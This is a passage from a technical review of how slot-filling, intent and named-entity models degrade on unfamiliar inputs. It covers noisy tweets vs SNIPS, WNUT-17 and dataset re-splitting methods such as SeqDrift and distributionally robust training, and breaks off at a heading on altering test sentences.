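Without the pipeline, each model scored 26 to 28 points lower on tweets than on SNIPS. The Bi-model scored about the same on the full set of tweets as on the OOD subset of SNIPS. With the pipeline, the gap between the datasets narrowed to 18–20 points.

Wang and Jin conclude that the pipeline helps more when a dataset contains more OOD patterns and OOV tokens. In the Bi-model's results, this holds for gains in points but not for error reduction, the share of the gap to a perfect score that the pipeline closed.

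| Bi-model | Gain on SNIPS | Gain on tweets | Error reduction on SNIPS | Error reduction on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.8 points | 11.0 points | 44% | 34% |
| OOD subset | 20.1 points | 32.1 points | 63% | 51% |
| OOV subset | 21.3 points | 30.8 points | 71% | 52% |

In all nine comparisons (three models with three scores each), the gain in points was larger on tweets and the error reduction was larger on SNIPS.

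The Bi-model started 31.7 points short of a perfect score on the OOD subset of SNIPS, so it could not have gained as much there as the 32.1 points it gained on tweets. The gain in points is still the more useful figure for someone who has to process tweets, since it reflects how many more slots are filled correctly. But the results do not show that the pipeline is better suited to noisy text. It removed a smaller share of the errors on tweets than on SNIPS, and it raised the Bi-model's OOD score on tweets only to about the model's original OOD score on SNIPS.

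The pipeline also improved intent predictions. On SNIPS, the Bi-model's accuracy rose from 98.85% to 99.28%, but that is only three more correct requests out of 700 and could easily be chance. On the 265 tweets, its accuracy rose from 73.21% (194 correct) to 81.13% (215 correct), and the other two models labeled 29 and 24 more tweets correctly. These gains are harder to attribute to chance, although an accuracy of 81% on 265 tweets still has a margin of error of almost five points either way.

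### Weak baselines and uncertain subsets

Wang and Jin's baseline for the Slot-Gated model, like Ray and colleagues', is below the published result. It scores 85.26% on SNIPS, compared with the published 88.80%. The pipeline raised the score to 89.31%, only half a point above the published figure. The two papers' baselines for the Attention BiRNN are identical.

Because these baselines match, the two methods can be compared directly on SNIPS. The pipeline scored only 1.1 points higher than iterative delexicalization with the Attention BiRNN and 1.2 points higher with the Slot-Gated model, so the older method had already achieved most of the pipeline's improvement over the unmodified models. Wang and Jin did not test the older method on tweets. They also did not test the parts of their pipeline separately, so it is unclear how much the unknown symbols or the merge step contributed.

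Wang and Jin also don't include a BERT baseline, although they cite a joint BERT model from 2019. The joint BERT model in Weld and colleagues' comparison scored slightly higher on SNIPS (96.9%) than the Bi-model with the pipeline (96.36%). Its advantage might have been larger on the tweets, where far more words are missing from the training data.

Wang and Jin also do not give the size of either subset. The Bi-model's overall scores imply that the OOD subset is at most 20% of SNIPS and 52% of the tweets, by the same calculation that gave limits of 22% and 55% for the OOV subset.

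The gains suggest that the subsets were smaller than this. If the pipeline changed nothing outside the OOD subset, the subset's share is roughly the overall gain divided by the gain on the subset, which is 2.84/20.07 = 14% for SNIPS and 11.04/32.12 = 34% for tweets. If the pipeline also improved the other items, the shares must be smaller.

The same calculation gives about 36% for the OOV subset of the tweets. Given the OOV rate, nearly every tweet should contain an unseen word, so 36% is even harder to explain than the 55% limit. The figures would make more sense if Wang and Jin had scored only the difficult slots within each tweet. The subset scores would then still show that those slots are hard, but not how an unseen word affects the rest of a tweet.

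### Other reasons the tweets are harder

OOD patterns and OOV tokens alone cannot explain the gap of more than 26 points between the datasets. SNIPS has 22 times as many training examples as the tweets and about six times as many training words. When trained on a tenth of the SNIPS training set, or roughly 1,300 requests, the recurrent model from He and colleagues scored only 65.9%. This is slightly below the Bi-model's 67.1% on tweets, even though the topic and style of the requests had not changed. A smaller training set also leaves more test words unseen, so the effects of training set size and OOV tokens partly overlap.

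But a small training set does not always lead to such low scores. The Attention BiRNN scored about 21 points higher on Ray and colleagues' Facebook requests than on the tweets, after training on only about 950 of them. Most of the slots in those requests held open-ended message text, but there were only four slot types, the OOV rate was 4.7%, and the message typically followed a simple command such as "tell Alice". The comparison suggests that open-ended text is manageable when the carrier phrase is regular and most words are familiar, neither of which is true of the tweets.

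The labels may also be harder to predict, because the start and end of a description are often debatable. Wang and Jin do not report how often their annotators agreed. Some of the models' errors on auxiliary text may therefore be reasonable readings that differ from the reference labels. Such differences can't explain most of the errors, because the Bi-model with the pipeline reached 69% on the OOD subset.

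Training the three models on 620 SNIPS requests would have shown how much of the gap comes from the amount of data. Splitting the tweets so that every account contributed to both training and test data would have reduced vocabulary differences without changing topic or length.

Later results for BERT-style models on similar tweets are much higher, but they come from an easier test. In *HUMAID-NER*, Ali, Basir and colleagues (2026) labeled 60,000 tweets about natural disasters with ten types of detail, such as locations, casualties and requests for aid. Their joint models identified these details and sorted each tweet into one of ten humanitarian categories. The models scored 84.1% to 87.3% on the details. On the categories, their macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight, was 73.6% to 76.1%.

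The labels for the details came from an existing tagger, word lists and search patterns, because labeling so many tweets by hand was not feasible. A model can score well by learning to reproduce these automatic labels, including their mistakes. People had labeled the categories, and scores on those were lower, though they use a different measure. Ali and colleagues trained on 43,200 tweets, about 70 times as many as Wang and Jin. They also reported results on the same validation tweets they used to choose the best version of each model, which tends to inflate scores slightly.

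Joint training can also involve a trade-off in these models. Each tweet provides a training signal for every word but only one for its category, so the word labels tended to dominate training. With fixed weights for the two tasks, the category score fell by 1.4 points as training continued. The version with the best category score, which used adjustable weights and froze most of the network halfway through training, had the lowest score on the word labels.

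### New names in social media posts

Named-entity recognition provides a second comparison between tidy and messy text. Its main test, WNUT-17, has been in use since 2017. Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues designed it so that models could not score well by memorizing names. *Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition* gives the example "so.. kktny in 30 mins?!", where even experts struggle to recognize "kktny" as a name.

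The training data are 1,000 older tweets. Derczynski and colleagues listed every name in them and excluded any new text containing any of those names. The test set has 1,287 texts from Reddit, Twitter and the question-and-answer site StackExchange, with about 1,070 names of people, places, companies, products, creative works and groups. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (Chaganti, 2026) reports that 98% of the test names do not occur in the training data, compared with 46% in the CoNLL news dataset.

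Seven teams entered in 2017, and their F1 scores ranged from 26.3% to 41.9%. *A Multi-task Approach for Named Entity Recognition in Social Media Data* (Aguilar, Maharjan and colleagues, 2017) describes the winning system, which had a precision of 57.5% but a recall of only 32.9%, so it missed two thirds of the names. On the development data, which consist of YouTube comments, it found 62% of people's names but only 5% of creative works.

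Derczynski and colleagues also calculated a score that counts each distinct name only once, so a model that recognizes "London" fifty times gets credit for it once. All seven systems scored one to three points lower on this measure, which suggests that they were better at recognizing names that recurred within the test.

Many of the errors resemble those in slot filling. Some systems found only "Andrew" in "Andrew Little", because "little" is also an ordinary word. Others labeled "swift" in "it swift" as a name, probably because Taylor Swift is common in training data. Titles were difficult because some are long, like *Miss Peregrine's Home for Peculiar Children*, and others consist of ordinary words, like *Rogue One*.

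### How scores on new names have changed

Scores on WNUT-17 have improved since 2017 but remain far below those on news. *Early Discovery of Emerging Entities in Microblogs* (2019) reports the best results of its time as 49.6% on WNUT-17 and 93.2% on CoNLL. In the first half of 2025, Zhang, Lan and colleagues compared a fine-tuned BERT model with several large language models, including GPT-4o, for *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026). They tested GPT-4o with no labeled examples and with the 500 training examples most similar to each test sentence. The highest score on the full test, 61.4%, comes from Jiang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density*. They trained a RoBERTa-based model with added paraphrases of some training tweets.

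Chaganti tested 300 sentences from each dataset. One model was GLiNER-large, a BERT-style network that finds names of any type the user specifies. Another system accepted a name if at least two of three large language models agreed on it. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| System | CoNLL news | WNUT-17 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2017 | not given | 41.9 | |
| Best of 2019 | 93.2 | 49.6 | 43.6 |
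| BERT, fine-tuned (Zhang and colleagues) | 87.9 | 50.3 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o, no examples (Zhang and colleagues) | 67.5 | 47.9 | 19.7 |
| GPT-4o, 500 examples (Zhang and colleagues) | 91.1 | 59.2 | 32.0 |
| RoBERTa with paraphrases (Jiang and colleagues) | not given | 61.4 | |
| GLiNER-large, 300 sentences (Chaganti) | 73.9 | 59.9 | 14.0 |
| Agreement of language models, 300 sentences (Chaganti) | 83.4 | 74.9 | 8.5 |

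The 74.9% in the last row comes from Chaganti's sample, which is smaller than the full test, so it is not a new record on that test. His detailed results also list four types of name instead of six, so the models may not have had to tell companies from other groups. But in his experiment, the three language models together scored 15 points higher than GLiNER-large on the same sentences. GLiNER-large did worst on products, at 42%, compared with 71% for people.

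Small differences between the other scores mean little. With about 1,070 names, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about three points. Results for the same model also vary between research groups. BERT scored 48.1% in Jiang and colleagues' table, 50.3% in Zhang and colleagues' and 53.0% in *NERsocial* (2024). *NERsocial* also reports 60.5% for an ordinary RoBERTa model, less than a point below the highest score, which came from a larger version of RoBERTa that used two extra layers and the paraphrases.

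### Whether new names cause the gap

WNUT-17 and CoNLL, like the tweets and SNIPS, differ in much more than the share of unseen names. CoNLL has about 14 times as many training sentences, its training and test sentences come from the same kind of source, and it was written by journalists, who write more carefully than the Reddit users in WNUT-17.

GPT-4o's results help separate some of these causes. Prompted without examples, it had no access to the training names of either dataset, yet it scored 19.7 points lower on WNUT-17 than on CoNLL, about half the gap for fine-tuned BERT. This gap probably reflects the informal writing and ambiguous labels of WNUT-17 more than names missing from a particular training set, although GPT-4o's pretraining data may also have included more about the names in CoNLL.

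The 500 examples then widened the gap. They raised GPT-4o's score by 23.6 points on CoNLL and 11.3 points on WNUT-17, cutting its errors by 73% and 22%. Here both measures show a smaller benefit on the noisy text. One likely reason is that CoNLL examples often contain the same names as the test sentences, or names used in the same way, while WNUT-17 examples almost never share a name with the test sentences. Much of the improvement on WNUT-17 may have come from examples showing the model how to apply the labels.

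Chaganti's results also suggest that something besides unseen names makes WNUT-17 hard. He trained none of the models on either dataset, but both GLiNER-large and the group of language models did worse on WNUT-17. Within each dataset, he found almost no relation between the share of unseen names in a text and a model's score. This last finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because none of the models had used the training sets that determine which names count as unseen.

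Jiang and colleagues argue that the main problem is a lack of helpful context. They contrast "Do you have tickets for Madison Square Garden?" with "Got tix 4 msg?", where the words around "msg" give little sign that it names a place. To test this, they trained two models on 23 samples of the WNUT-17 training data. The models' scores correlated strongly, between 0.72 and 0.80, with a measure they call information density.

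However, the measure is mainly the share of words that belong to names, adjusted for length, and does not account for whether the surrounding words are informative. A sample with a higher density contains more names to learn from, which alone could raise the score. The paraphrasing experiment has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues had a language model translate sentences into another language and back, but only sentences that contained names and came from parts of the data with few names. With a smaller RoBERTa model, F1 rose from 57.4% to 59.3%, whereas paraphrasing the whole training set lowered it to 56.4%. Selective paraphrasing added more varied contexts, as intended, but it also increased the proportion of training sentences with names.

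The names have also become less new. *Early Discovery of Emerging Entities in Microblogs* points out that WNUT-17 counts a name as emerging if it is absent from certain older data, even if it is already well known, as with "iPhone". A language model trained on recent web text has probably seen *Rogue One* and most of the other names many times, so its errors on WNUT-17 are more likely to come from sparse context, unusual spelling or disagreements about labels than from unseen names.

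## Re-splitting a dataset so that the test holds unseen values, phrasings or combinations

SNIPS and the incident tweets differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference lowers a model's score. Researchers can avoid most of these differences by re-splitting a single dataset, choosing which requests go into the training set and which into the test set. For example, if every request with the phrase "between ... and ..." goes into the test set, the model has to handle that phrasing without having trained on it. The sentences are still natural, and their labels do not change.

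### Moving whole clusters into the test set

Broscheit and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of covariate shift (changed inputs with the same correct labels), but no public dataset showed how real users' requests change. Their method, SeqDrift, instead uses the variety that already exists within a dataset. It has five steps:

1. Pool the original training, validation and test requests.
2. List the short phrases in each request. For a test of unseen values, use only the words inside slots, such as "too poetic". For a test of unseen phrasings, replace each slot value with its label and include the words around it, which gives phrases like "add SONG by ARTIST" and "to my PLAYLIST".
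3. Group requests with similar phrases into clusters (100 for SNIPS).
4. Pick clusters at random and move each one into the test set as a whole, unless this would give the test set too many examples of some label.
5. Fill any remaining places in the test set with random requests from unused clusters, and divide the rest between training and validation.

To compare requests, the method represents each one as a vector with an entry for each of the 10,000 most frequent phrases. If the request contains a phrase of n words, the entry for that phrase is n². Otherwise it is 0. The similarity calculation multiplies matching entries, so a shared four-word phrase contributes 16 × 16 = 256, while a shared two-word phrase contributes only 4 × 4 = 16. Requests that share a long stretch of wording therefore tend to fall in the same cluster. One ATIS cluster contains "show flights between boston and philadelphia"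 and "what flights are between boston and atlanta in july".

The label rule in the fourth step prevents a different kind of shift, in how often each label appears. Without it, a score could fall just because the test set contained more of a difficult slot type. If the test set should hold 5% of the data and 1,000 requests ask for music by a particular artist, it has room for about 50 of them, so a cluster of 70 stays out. The rule also keeps the largest clusters out of the test set, so the unseen phrasings tend to be less common ones.

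Broscheit and colleagues trained a joint BERT model on re-split versions of four datasets: ATIS, SNIPS, MIT (which has only two intents), and the part of TOP without nested intents. The table gives the change from validation to test in percentage points.

| Dataset | Slot F1, unseen values | Slot F1, unseen phrasings | Intent accuracy, unseen values | Intent accuracy, unseen phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
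| ATIS | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| SNIPS | −3.7 | −5.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| MIT | −2.0 | −2.9 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| TOP | −2.7 | −5.2 | −1.1 | −1.2 |

Unseen phrasings lowered slot F1 more than unseen values on every dataset except ATIS. On ATIS, unseen phrasings lowered intent accuracy instead, which fits the earlier finding that models link single carrier words in ATIS to intents.

These figures probably understate the effect, because the test sets also contain the random requests from the last step. In the tests of unseen phrasings, only 75% of the SNIPS test requests and 45% of the TOP ones came from clusters the method had moved. If the other requests were no harder than the validation requests, slot F1 must have fallen by about 7 points on the moved SNIPS requests and 12 points on the moved TOP requests.

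### A two-part definition of robustness

Broscheit and colleagues call model B more robust than model A only if it meets two conditions, where E is a model's score:

E(B, test) > E(A, test)

E(B, validation) − E(B, test) < E(A, validation) − E(A, test)

B must score higher on the shifted test and lose less between validation and test. Some invented scores show why both conditions are necessary.

| Model | Validation | Shifted test | Drop | More robust than A? |
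|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 5 | |
| B | 80 | 79 | 1 | no, it scores lower on the test |
| C | 98 | 92 | 6 | no, it loses more |
| D | 95 | 93 | 2 | yes |

Model B loses very little, but only because it was already poor on familiar requests. Model C is better than A overall and handles more of the unfamiliar requests, but it is more sensitive to the shift. The definition is meant to isolate this sensitivity, so it is not a guide to which model to use, and most users would prefer C to A.

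### Training on the worst-served requests

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so rare phrasings have little influence on it. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) treats the training data as a mixture of groups and tries to do well even on the worst-served group:

θ̂ = arg min_θ max_{Q ∈ U} E_Q[ℓ(x, y; θ)]

Here Q is one mix of requests, U is the set of mixes the model should handle, and E_Q is the average loss on a mix. Suppose a model could end training with a loss of 0.10 on a common phrasing and 2.00 on a rare one, or with 0.15 and 0.80. If 99% of requests use the common phrasing, the average losses are 0.119 and 0.157, so the first outcome is better under the ordinary training objective. If U includes a mix of only the rare phrasing, the second is better under DRO, because its worst loss is 0.80 instead of 2.00.

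Nobody knows which groups future users will belong to, so DRO methods differ mainly in how they find the requests that the model handles badly. Broscheit and colleagues compared six methods with ordinary training in 16 settings, eight on SNIPS and eight on TOP. The last two columns show the number of settings in which each method did significantly better or worse than ordinary training.

| Method | What it trains on | Better | Worse |
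|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | the k largest losses in each batch of 32 requests | 7 | 0 |
| Top-k by cluster | the k largest losses in whichever cluster has the highest | 9 | 0 |
| Top-k, learned groups | the same, with groups that a small extra network forms during training | 5 | 1 |
| Top-k, overlapping learned groups | the same, but a request can belong partly to several groups | 3 | 6 |
| Topic-CVaR | clusters with the highest losses so far | 1 | 6 |
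| Group-DRO | all clusters, with more weight on those with high losses so far | 1 | 11 |

Top-k by cluster did best, but it uses the clusters that Broscheit and colleagues used to create the shift, which a company would not know. Plain top-k did almost as well without using any groups. Repeated comparisons raised the chance of a false positive to 18.5% in each setting, so about three of a method's 16 results could be accidental. Seven or nine improvements with no losses are still hard to explain by chance.

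However, top-k raised the average of slot F1 and intent accuracy only slightly, from 96.4% to 96.6% on SNIPS and from 92.3% to 92.5% on TOP. The shifts had lowered the ordinary model's average by about two points, so top-k recovered only about a tenth of the loss.

Top-k's advantage over ordinary training also shrank when the model had some information about the shift. In half of the settings, Broscheit and colleagues left a tenth of each moved cluster in the training data. These leaked examples made up 2–3% of that data. Top-k beat ordinary training in three of the four SNIPS settings without them, but in only one of the four with them. Its wins also fell from three to one when the validation requests, like the test requests, came from unfamiliar clusters, because ordinary training could then stop at a better point and use better hyperparameters.

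These counts are only suggestive because there are so few settings, but the leaked examples had a clearer effect on ordinary training. With about 200 leaked requests in the SNIPS training data, unseen phrasings lowered slot F1 by 3.9 points instead of 5.2. On TOP, the drop shrank from 5.2 to 3.7 points, but on MIT it grew slightly. Finding a few hundred examples of a new phrasing may therefore help more than changing the training objective.

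### Unseen utterances and unseen speakers

A standard split can fail to test new phrasings. In Fluent Speech Commands, a dataset of spoken commands for a home assistant, every sentence in the test set also occurs in the training set, spoken by someone else. Arora, Ostapenko and colleagues (2021) therefore created separate test sets for unseen speakers and for unseen utterances in *Rethinking End-to-End Evaluation of Decomposable Tasks*. They kept the mix of intents and the length of the commands similar in training and test.

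They also created a harder version of each. For the hard speaker set, they favored recordings in which Google's speech recognizer mistook one word for another. For the hard utterance set, they favored commands that share few words and word pairs with the training set. The models predict the intent directly from the sound. The table compares the accuracy (%) of a model trained only on the commands with that of one first trained on other recordings to recognize speech.

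| Test set | No pretraining | Pretrained on speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8 | 99.1 |
| Random split | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Unseen speakers | 92.0 | 94.2 |
| Unseen utterances | 78.1 | 88.2 |
| Hard unseen speakers | 87.2 | 92.3 |
| Hard unseen utterances | 68.2 | 78.3 |

The random split is a better baseline than the original split, because the original test speakers were all native English speakers, which made that test unusually easy. Compared with the random split, the pretrained model scores 9.0 points lower on unseen utterances and 3.0 points lower on unseen speakers.

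By a standard measure of overlap, 98% of the words and 87% of the word pairs in the unseen utterances also occurred in the training commands. For the hard set, the figures were 91% and 70%. The models therefore had trouble mainly with familiar words in unfamiliar arrangements, which are better described as OOD patterns than as OOV tokens.

The new splits also revealed differences between models that scored similarly on the original test. Pretraining added 2.3 points on the original test but 10.1 on unseen utterances. In another experiment, when Arora and colleagues gave a model word vectors that carry information about meaning, its accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.3% on unseen utterances but hardly changed on the original test or on unseen speakers, as one would expect if the vectors helped with language rather than sound.

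The hard sets require more caution because selecting difficult recordings can also bring in noisy or mislabeled ones. Arora and colleagues tried to exclude such recordings and recommend using the hard sets only alongside the ordinary unseen sets.

### New combinations of familiar slots

A request can also be unfamiliar because it combines details in a new way. A model may have trained on "show flights to boston" and "find flights from atlanta" but never on a request with both a departure city and a destination. *Compositional Generalization in Spoken Language Understanding* (Ray, Shen and Jin, 2023) tested this on ATIS and SNIPS with two new splits.

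For the first split, they removed every training request with more than one slot whose set of slot types also appeared in the test set. For the second, they trained only on requests with at most two slots and tested on requests with up to seven, using slot combinations missing from the training set. In both splits, they replaced unseen slot values in the test requests with values from the training data, so that unseen values could not affect the result.

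Joint BERT models trained on the full training set reached a slot F1 of about 97% to 99% on these test requests. On the reduced training sets, new combinations lowered slot F1 by about 1 point on ATIS and 3 on SNIPS. Training on short requests lowered it by about 7 points on ATIS and 5 on SNIPS.

But removing requests also left the models with much less training data.

| Split | Training requests left | Share of the original | Loss in slot F1 |
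|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS, new combinations | 1,229 | 25% | about 1 point |
| SNIPS, new combinations | 1,939 | 14% | about 3 points |
| ATIS, short training requests | 1,494 | 30% | about 7 points |
| SNIPS, short training requests | 7,107 | 52% | about 5 points |

He and colleagues' BERT model lost about five points when they trained it on a random tenth of SNIPS, with no combinations deliberately withheld. The smaller training set could therefore explain the whole three-point loss on new combinations in SNIPS. It is less likely to explain the results with short training requests, particularly on SNIPS, where half the data remained. Training on an equally small random sample would have shown whether the smaller training set caused the losses.

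The number of slots may also not have been the main difficulty in the second split. On ATIS, the BERT model scored only 76.0% on test requests with two slots, although it had trained on two-slot requests, and 95.8% on those with six. On SNIPS, its score stayed between 91% and 94% for requests with three to six slots. The ATIS test set has only 163 requests, so the score for any one slot count is uncertain, but there is no sign of a steady decline as the number of slots increases.

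Ray and colleagues suspected that BERT used one slot as evidence for another. For example, when labeling "rock" in "play rock from the eighties", the model attended more to "eighties" than to "play". They added a term to the loss that encourages words in different slots to attend to different parts of the request. They also created longer training examples by joining pairs of requests with the same intent but different slots.

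Together, the changes raised slot F1 by about 5 points on ATIS and 4 on SNIPS when the original training requests were short. Most of this gain came from joining requests. On the standard tests, the changes added less than 0.3 points, so those tests alone would have given little reason to adopt them. However, joining requests also creates new slot combinations, possibly including some that the split had withheld. Part of the gain may come from filling that gap in the training data rather than from better generalization.

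### Changing the training set and keeping the test set

Comparing validation and test scores can mislead because the test requests might have been harder even if the training set had contained similar examples. Porjazovski and colleagues avoided this problem in two of their experiments by keeping the test set fixed and changing only the training data.

They used SLURP, a collection of 72,395 recordings of requests to an assistant. Each request has a broad scenario, such as "play", and an action, such as "game" or "podcast". Their model, WavLM, predicts the scenario directly from the sound. They measured its F1 score (in %) under four kinds of shift.

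| What is unfamiliar in the test | Familiar version | Unfamiliar version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 85.6 | 52.7 | 32.9 |
| Combinations of scenario and action | 80.9 | 61.1 | 19.8 |
| Pairs of actions in two joined requests | 88.9 | 82.6 | 6.3 |
| Microphone | 85.4 | 69.9 | 15.5 |

Porjazovski and colleagues label the first row "out-of-vocabulary", but it concerns unseen actions, not unseen words. In their example from the "play" scenario, the training set contains "launch super mario" and the test set contains a request for the next episode of a podcast. For the familiar version, they replaced half of the training data with requests that shared the test set's intents, but kept the training set's size and mix of scenarios the same. The 32.9-point difference therefore cannot come from a harder test set or a smaller training set.

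Part of the difference may come from the labels, though. Without examples, even a person might not know whether SLURP's designers had put podcasts under "play", "music" or "audio", because the correct answer depends partly on a convention that the training data no longer show.

For the second row, they wanted familiar scenarios and actions in unfamiliar combinations. They measured the similarity of the training and test sets with

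C(P, Q) = Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of label k in the two sets and α is a constant between 0 and 1. The result is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the sets have no labels in common. In the difficult split, similarity was 0.83 for actions and 0.84 for scenarios, but only 0.39 for their combinations. Most combinations still occurred in both sets, but in very different proportions. The mix of scenarios changed too, so this is not purely covariate shift, and some of the 19.8-point loss may have come from the new mix.

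The comparisons for joined requests and microphones are better controlled because the familiar and unfamiliar versions of the joined requests share a test set, and the two microphone tests use the same speakers. When the model had to predict the full intent instead of the scenario, changing the microphone lowered its score from 79.7% to 42.1%.

Porjazovski and colleagues also tried top-k training, which trains on the examples with the largest losses, with k = 2. It raised the score on unseen actions from 52.7% to 54.1% and on unseen pairs of actions from 82.6% to 87.4%. But it lowered the score on unseen combinations of scenario and action from 61.1% to 57.6%, and on the unfamiliar microphone from 69.9% to 63.7%. The training recordings all came from headsets, so the examples with the largest losses were probably difficult for reasons unrelated to the microphone. Training on such examples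 can help only if some of them resemble the requests the model will later receive.

### The same intents in other datasets

Khosla and Gangadharaiah took unfamiliar test requests from other datasets instead of splitting a single one. They matched intents by hand across six datasets and found 16 groups of intents with a shared meaning, such as checking the weather. Their two benchmarks are CLINC14-COV, with 14 intents and 1,400 training requests, and HWU12-COV, with 12 intents and 5,055 training requests.

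The next table gives F1 on supported intents (%) for a BERT classifier that rejects a request if its vector is too far from those of the training requests.

| Benchmark and training data | Familiar source | Other sources | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC14-COV, all requests | 92.1 | 71.9 | 20.2 |
| CLINC14-COV, five per intent | 83.5 | 67.0 | 16.5 |
| HWU12-COV, all requests | 92.4 | 84.3 | 8.1 |
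| HWU12-COV, five per intent | 73.1 | 73.1 | 0.0 |

With five training examples per intent, the drop on HWU12-COV disappeared, but the score on unfamiliar requests was still 11 points lower than with the full training set. Under the two-part definition, this does not support Khosla and Gangadharaiah's suggestion that training on a few examples may make a classifier more robust because it has less opportunity to overfit.

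Another classifier learned to reject unsupported requests by training on artificial ones. On CLINC14-COV, it scored 92.2% on familiar requests, about the same as the classifier in the table, but only 57.6% on requests from other sources. Learning a tight boundary around familiar wording seems to have made it reject or mislabel more requests with unfamiliar wording.

Combining datasets makes the shift more realistic, since the requests come from different people following different instructions. But the intents from different datasets may not match exactly. For example, one of the 16 groups joins two CLINC intents, one for the time and one for the date, with a single intent that covers both in other datasets. Some of the errors may come from such mismatches.

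### Re-split tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests try to separate several kinds of shift in one experiment. Hacioglu and colleagues (2025) split their second set of call-center recordings in two, using one part to test familiar slots under new acoustic conditions and the other to test new slots under those conditions.

*Known Intents, New Combinations* (Nandy, 2026) applied the idea to requests with more than one intent, such as canceling a meeting and then playing music. A program generated the requests from ten intents, with five wordings for each. Nandy trained models on 27 of the 45 possible pairs of intents and held out the other 18, along with one wording of each intent. A very small version of BERT read the whole request at once. Another model, trained only on single intents, split the request at connecting words such as "and then" and classified each clause separately. The figures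 are the percentage of requests for which a model found exactly the right intents.

| Test requests | Small BERT, whole request | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| Unseen pairs | 91.5 | 95.7 |
| Unseen pairs, new connecting words | 77.6 | 93.9 |
| Unseen pairs, longer and noisier requests | 48.9 | 62.5 |
| Unseen pairs, unseen wordings | 11.0 | 49.8 |
| Unseen groups of three | 0.0 | 91.1 |

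Unseen wordings were a much greater problem than unseen pairs. When Nandy gave the clause-by-clause model the correct clause boundaries, the model still found both intents in only 49.4% of requests with unseen wordings. If its errors on the two clauses were independent, it classified about 70% of single clauses correctly, since 0.7² = 0.49. With correct boundaries, it made no errors on requests with new connecting words, so its earlier errors on those requests came from splitting them in the wrong place.

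BERT's score of zero on groups of three is less informative, because BERT had to predict the number of intents and no training request had more than two. The generated sentences are also much less varied than real ones, and a model trained on only four wordings of an intent has little basis for recognizing a fifth. Nandy did not test slot filling.

### How the choice of split affects the result

A researcher who re-splits a dataset chooses what will be unfamiliar in the test set and how unfamiliar it will be, and this choice affects how far accuracy drops. In *Splytters*, Larson and Shah (2026) tested this with a software library that can divide a dataset in 31 ways. They trained a simple classifier on CLINC-150, a dataset of requests with 150 supported intents, and it classified 97.7% correctly with a random split. Moving whole clusters to the test set, much as SeqDrift does, lowered accuracy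 by 6.2 points. Across eight methods designed to make the test harder, the drop ranged from 4.3 to 18.8 points.

The largest drop came from filling the test set with requests whose intent is unusual for their cluster. The size of the drop depended heavily on the number of clusters. Across 12 datasets of text, images and sound, varying the number from 5 to 200 changed the drop by a median of 15.9 points. Broscheit and colleagues chose 100 clusters by inspecting the groups rather than by looking for the largest drop, but a different number might still have given noticeably different results.

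A test set can be very different from the training set without being harder. On a set of movie reviews, one method put mostly short sentences in the training set and long ones in the test set. A program could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly, but accuracy did not fall. Larson and Shah warn that with so many methods available, it is easy to pick a split that makes a model look good or bad. They recommend always reporting the score on a random split too.

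Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) found in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that even splits designed to make the training and test data as different as possible often underestimated models' errors on newly collected text of the same kind. New text can differ from the existing data in ways that re-splitting cannot reproduce.

The best model can also differ from one split to another. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) ranked six types of model on 18 splits of four datasets, most of them designed to test new combinations. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged 0.22 between different splits and 0.76 between repeated training runs on the same split. Rankings tended to be more similar between splits of the same dataset than between splits that defined "new combination" in the same way. Although these datasets involve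 translating sentences into commands, database queries or logical formulas, the result is a reason not to assume that the best method on a re-split SNIPS will also be best elsewhere. The mixed results for top-k on speech are an example.

The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A music service that adds new artists every week would learn most from a test of unseen values, while a company launching an assistant in a region with different everyday expressions would learn more from unseen phrasings.

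### Words the model met before training

A singer whom SeqDrift keeps out of the training set may still have appeared in the text used to pretrain the model, which for BERT includes Wikipedia. The same is true of the names in WNUT-17 and of held-out phrasings such as "flights between Boston and Philadelphia", which is ordinary English. The losses that Broscheit and colleagues measured may therefore be smaller than they would be on names that came into use after pretraining.

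Sun and colleagues found that the choice of words in a split could strongly affect their conclusions, and that splits agreed more when they controlled which words could have appeared in a model's pretraining data. One way to do this is to replace the withheld words with invented ones. However, a model may then do worse partly because its tokenizer splits the invented words into unusual pieces, which would not happen with most real names.

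Models that connect images and text have a similar problem. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as fewer of the combinations in the test items had occurred in training. For three existing benchmarks, they had to estimate this overlap using another dataset as a stand-in for the training data. Researchers who re-split SNIPS for a large language model would also have to estimate the overlap if its developer has not published the training text. They could avoid this by testing on requests written after the model's training ended, but those requests would form a new dataset, with the differences in style and labeling that re-splitting was meant to remove.

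## Altering test sentences while keeping their meaning

Altering the test requests measures the effect of rewording alone. For example, a researcher can rewrite "book a flight from San Jose to NYC" as "can you book me a flight from San Jose to NYC" and score the same trained model on both. The cities, the correct frame and the training data stay the same, so any new error must come from the rewording. Re-splitting a dataset changes which requests are in the test set, so part of any drop in performance may come from requests that are harder for some other reason.

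Pairing also makes small drops easier to detect. Suppose a model gets 190 of 200 requests right before rewording and 170 after. If 22 requests went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, the standard error of the 10-point drop is √(22 + 2 − 20²/200)/200, or 2.3 points, and the margin of error is 4.6 points. With two separate sets of 200 requests, the margin would be 5.8 points.

The comparison is fair only if the original label still fits the altered request, and useful only if the alteration resembles what users say or type.

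### Seven alterations to ATIS and SNIPS

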